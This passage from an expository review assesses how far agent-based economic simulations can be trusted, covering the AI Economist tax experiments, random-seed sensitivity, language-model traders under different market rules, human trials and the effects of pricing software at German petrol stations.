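The Lucas critique also applies to the numbers researchers choose. Zheng and colleagues set skills and labour costs so that the agents' incomes would roughly match those in the US. For the 2020 version, they based this match on trial runs under the US tax schedule. Other combinations of skills and labour costs might produce the same incomes under US taxes but respond differently to a new schedule.

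Simulated agents fitted to human behaviour under one rule may still behave unlike people under another. Evans and colleagues used a laboratory market in which prices fluctuated more among human participants than they would among perfectly rational ones. They adjusted how rational their simulated agents were until the distribution of prices matched the human data. This makes the agents more realistic in that market, but people may think harder when a new rule raises the stakes, so the level of rationality estimated under the old rule may be wrong under the new one.

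Elsewhere in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues write more cautiously that their conclusions from Gather-Trade-Build are not meant for the real world.

### Sensitivity to the map, the seed and the training

The AI Economist's lead over Saez's formula was smaller with ten agents than with four. The planner's tax rates also depended on where the most skilled agents lived. In one group of experiments, water divided the map into a half with both wood and stone and a half with only stone. When the two most skilled agents lived in the richer half, the planner taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they lived in the poorer half, it did the opposite.

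Repeated runs of the same economy produced similar tax schedules. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15 when they came from the same economy and 0.57 when they came from different ones. A schedule learned in one economy is therefore a poor guide to the best schedule for another.

Other simulations vary much more between runs. A program's chance events depend on a starting number called the random seed. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) tested how much the choice of seed matters in a simulation with 100 households and a government that learns to set taxes. Sharma compared versions with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds for each.

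The payment lowered the Gini index of wealth by 0.039 on average. If the analysis treats the 44 runs as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval extends from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so the payment might have had no effect. If it instead compares the two versions seed by seed, the interval narrows to a fall of between 0.027 and 0.052. The reason is that the variance of the estimated difference is

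(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where n is the number of seeds, σ₁ and σ₀ measure how much the results vary across seeds with and without the payment, and ρ is the correlation between the two. For the Gini index of wealth, ρ was 0.963, so most of the luck cancelled out. Without pairing, Sharma would have needed roughly 20 times as many runs for the same precision.

Pairing does not remove the differences between seeds. Sharma suggests that the government settles into one of a few quite different tax systems, depending on the seed. When the government aimed for both output and equality, introducing the payment typically changed output only about 6% as much as changing the seed did. The simulation can therefore show whether the payment reduces inequality in this model, but it cannot reliably forecast output.

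An average can also describe an outcome that hardly ever happens. In Lee's market with four DeepSeek sellers, the sellers earned an average of 24% of a monopoly's extra profit across 20 runs, but ten runs ended close to competition and five close to monopoly.

Results also depend on how the agents are trained. In the standard pricing market, sellers trained with soft actor-critic colluded much less than those trained with Q-learning. Q-learners with frozen policies lost most of their coordination when they were paired with new partners.

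### The same traders under five sets of rules

Anyone who builds a simulated market has to decide how trading works. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much this choice matters, using language models as traders.

Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply one at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once per period. The best outcome is three trades, which create a total gain of 120 (70 + 45 + 5). The traders know only their own value or cost and what happened in earlier periods. Chupilkin kept all of this fixed and changed only the rules of exchange:

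- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive in random order and accept an existing offer, make a new one or pass.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers choose among them.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers choose.
- In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and both name a price once.

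Four models played ten markets of five periods under each set of rules, for 1,000 market periods in all. The table gives the share of the possible gain that the traders achieved, first on average and then for two of the models:

| Rules | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
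| Posted offers | 66.5% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The rules changed the results about as much as the choice of model did. Claude seemed a far more capable trader than Gemini in a double auction, but Gemini seemed more capable in bargaining. The call market worked best for three of the four models, while Claude did better in the double auction.

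In the AI Economist, agents trade wood and stone through a continuous double auction. Its finding that taxes on the top earner hurt the gatherers depends on how much agents trade and at what price, so different trading rules might make that effect larger or smaller.

Chupilkin's experiment is small, with one set of values and costs and only five periods per market. Each trader in the double auction had only one turn per period, which may have lowered the gains. Even so, the experiment shows that researchers should vary the rules of a simulated market before they attribute a result to the agents.

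### Language models are not human traders

Economists expect double auctions to come close to the competitive outcome. In Struski and colleagues' experiments, language models approached it more slowly than people did, or not at all. In Chupilkin's version of the auction, Gemini achieved barely a third of the possible gain.

Surprisingly, the models that set the prices also gave most of the gains to the other side. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14% when buyers named them. People trading for their own money would have a strong reason to ask for more, whereas Chupilkin's models had no money at stake and no training on the market's profits. Some language models also recognise that they are in a simulation, which may change how they behave.

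Such differences matter less if the real participants will be language models. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that groups of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not just as stand-ins for human society. They also find that economic simulations with language models are generally small and constrained. A marketplace can study its actual participants by testing the models its sellers use, but it still has to reproduce the models' instructions and the market they will trade in.

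### Trying the learned taxes on people

Zheng and colleagues tested one of their tax schedules on people in 2020. They recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each group played the building game under four tax systems in random order: the learned schedule, Saez's, the US schedule and no taxes. Each game lasted five minutes and covered ten tax years. Participants earned $5 plus a bonus based on their utility in the game, averaging $11.26 per half-hour session.

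The researchers simplified the game for human players. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they counted only building as labour. People produced less than the agents had, so they divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

In the first batch of games, the learned tax schedule did about as well as Saez's schedule and the US schedule on the product of equality and productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

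This is encouraging, because nobody retrained the schedule for people. But the trials tested much less than the full AI Economist:

- The schedule was fixed. The planner that beat Saez's formula by 16% in the 2020 simulation could change its rates every year, whereas the fixed schedule was only about as good as Saez's even with simulated agents. The trials therefore don't show whether the 16% gain would carry over.
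- Without trading, the top earner could not buy less from the gatherers, which was one reason the formula fell short in the simulation.
- Players had only five minutes under each schedule per session, which left little time to discover tax gaming.

Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins. They wanted to exclude games with connection problems or inactive players, but a tax system that discouraged work could also push output below that limit. In the first batch, they treated each participant as a separate observation even though all four players in a game share the same result, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with that many independent observations.

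People also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the trained agents had not done. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains this, since agents that can trade may profit from leaving others free to gather. A planner trained only on the simulated agents had no examples of blocking to learn from. Koster and colleagues reduced this problem by training their planner on imitations of real players before testing its rule on new people.

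### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market concerns pricing at German petrol stations, which since 2013 have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses their reports from 2016 to 2018 to study what happened when advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017.

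The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In the 2021 draft, they measured how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

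Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest, for example by having better managers. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its head office supported it. That support should not depend on conditions at any one station. The method could still mislead if brands changed other parts of their pricing strategy at the same time.

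The main results concern margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices:

| Local market | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations, because if it only predicted demand better, a station should have gained from it even when its competitor didn't use it. In markets where both had adopted the software, stations became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

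Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the software having to learn. If it learned to keep prices high, it either needed far fewer price changes than the simulated Q-learners or changed prices much more often than once an hour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, note that such software begins by training on past data, which could shorten the learning period after adoption.

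A later version of the study, which Clark and Ershov summarise, used four signs of adoption, including how prices responded to oil prices and the weather, and classified only about 20% of stations as adopters. It estimated that margins rose by about 15% across all adopters, compared with 9% in the draft. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends on how researchers identify which stations use the software. The central pattern held up, and in the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

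The study supports the warning from the simulations but does not confirm their explanation. Nobody outside the companies knows how the software worked, or whether competing stations had bought it from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software firms or petrol brands.

### A model fitted to the pandemic

Another way to narrow the gap is to build the simulation from real data. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, did this for Covid-19 in the US. Their model has 51 learning agents, one for each state and one for Washington, DC. Each decides how strict its public health measures should be, while a federal planner decides how much to pay citizens directly. All of them try to balance deaths against economic output.

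Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation's disease spread, vaccinations and unemployment to real data. They also limited the agents and the planner to simple formulas so people could see what drove each decision. The learned rules, which responded strongly to recovery and vaccination rates, achieved significantly higher welfare in the simulation than the measures governments had taken. This remained true when the researchers made the model overestimate or underestimate infection rates.

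The comparison favours the learned rules because they were trained in a model fitted to data that governments did not have when they acted. The robustness test changes only numbers within the model, not its structure. For example, the model assumes that states accept more unemployment to save lives when federal payments are higher. If that assumption is wrong, adjusting the infection rate will not reveal the error.

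The Lucas critique applies here too. Only the states and the federal government learn in the simulation. Trott and colleagues used past data to estimate how citizens respond to restrictions. People might respond differently to a government that followed the learned rules, especially if they could predict when restrictions would end.

### Possible failures, better rules and exact numbers

Researchers use simulations to show that a failure is possible, to rank rules and to predict the size of an effect. These uses need very different amounts of evidence.

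A single reproducible example can show that a failure is possible, as long as nobody programmed it in and the agents' actions have real counterparts. Published examples include Q-learners that keep prices high and simulated taxpayers that move income between years. Sensitivity to random seeds or training matters little here, because a failure that occurs in one run out of ten is still possible. These examples don't show how often the failure would occur in a real market.

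Researchers can rank one rule above another only if it still comes out ahead when they change the random seeds, the learning method, the number of participants and details such as how trading works. Some experiments include part of this test. Johnson and colleagues varied how their sellers learned, and the dynamic display rule helped buyers far more often than the simpler one. A ranking meant for people should also hold when people play. Trials of Koster and colleagues' allocation rules and of the AI Economist provide some evidence that rankings can hold, but only from short games with small groups.

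Predicting the size of an effect is the most demanding use of a simulation. Researchers have to fit the simulation to real data and then predict results they did not use for fitting. If they want to predict the effects of a new rule, Lucas's argument implies that the test should include a change of rules. Trott and colleagues took the first step, fitting their simulation to real data. Assad and colleagues measured a real effect, but no simulation had predicted its size.

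Researchers could use the German data as a test by fitting a simulated petrol market to prices from 2016, adding pricing software and predicting what would happen to margins without looking at the later data. They could then compare the prediction with the measured rise of about 38% and the delay of about a year. This would test the model's response to new technology, but testing its response to a new rule would require data from before and after a change in regulation.
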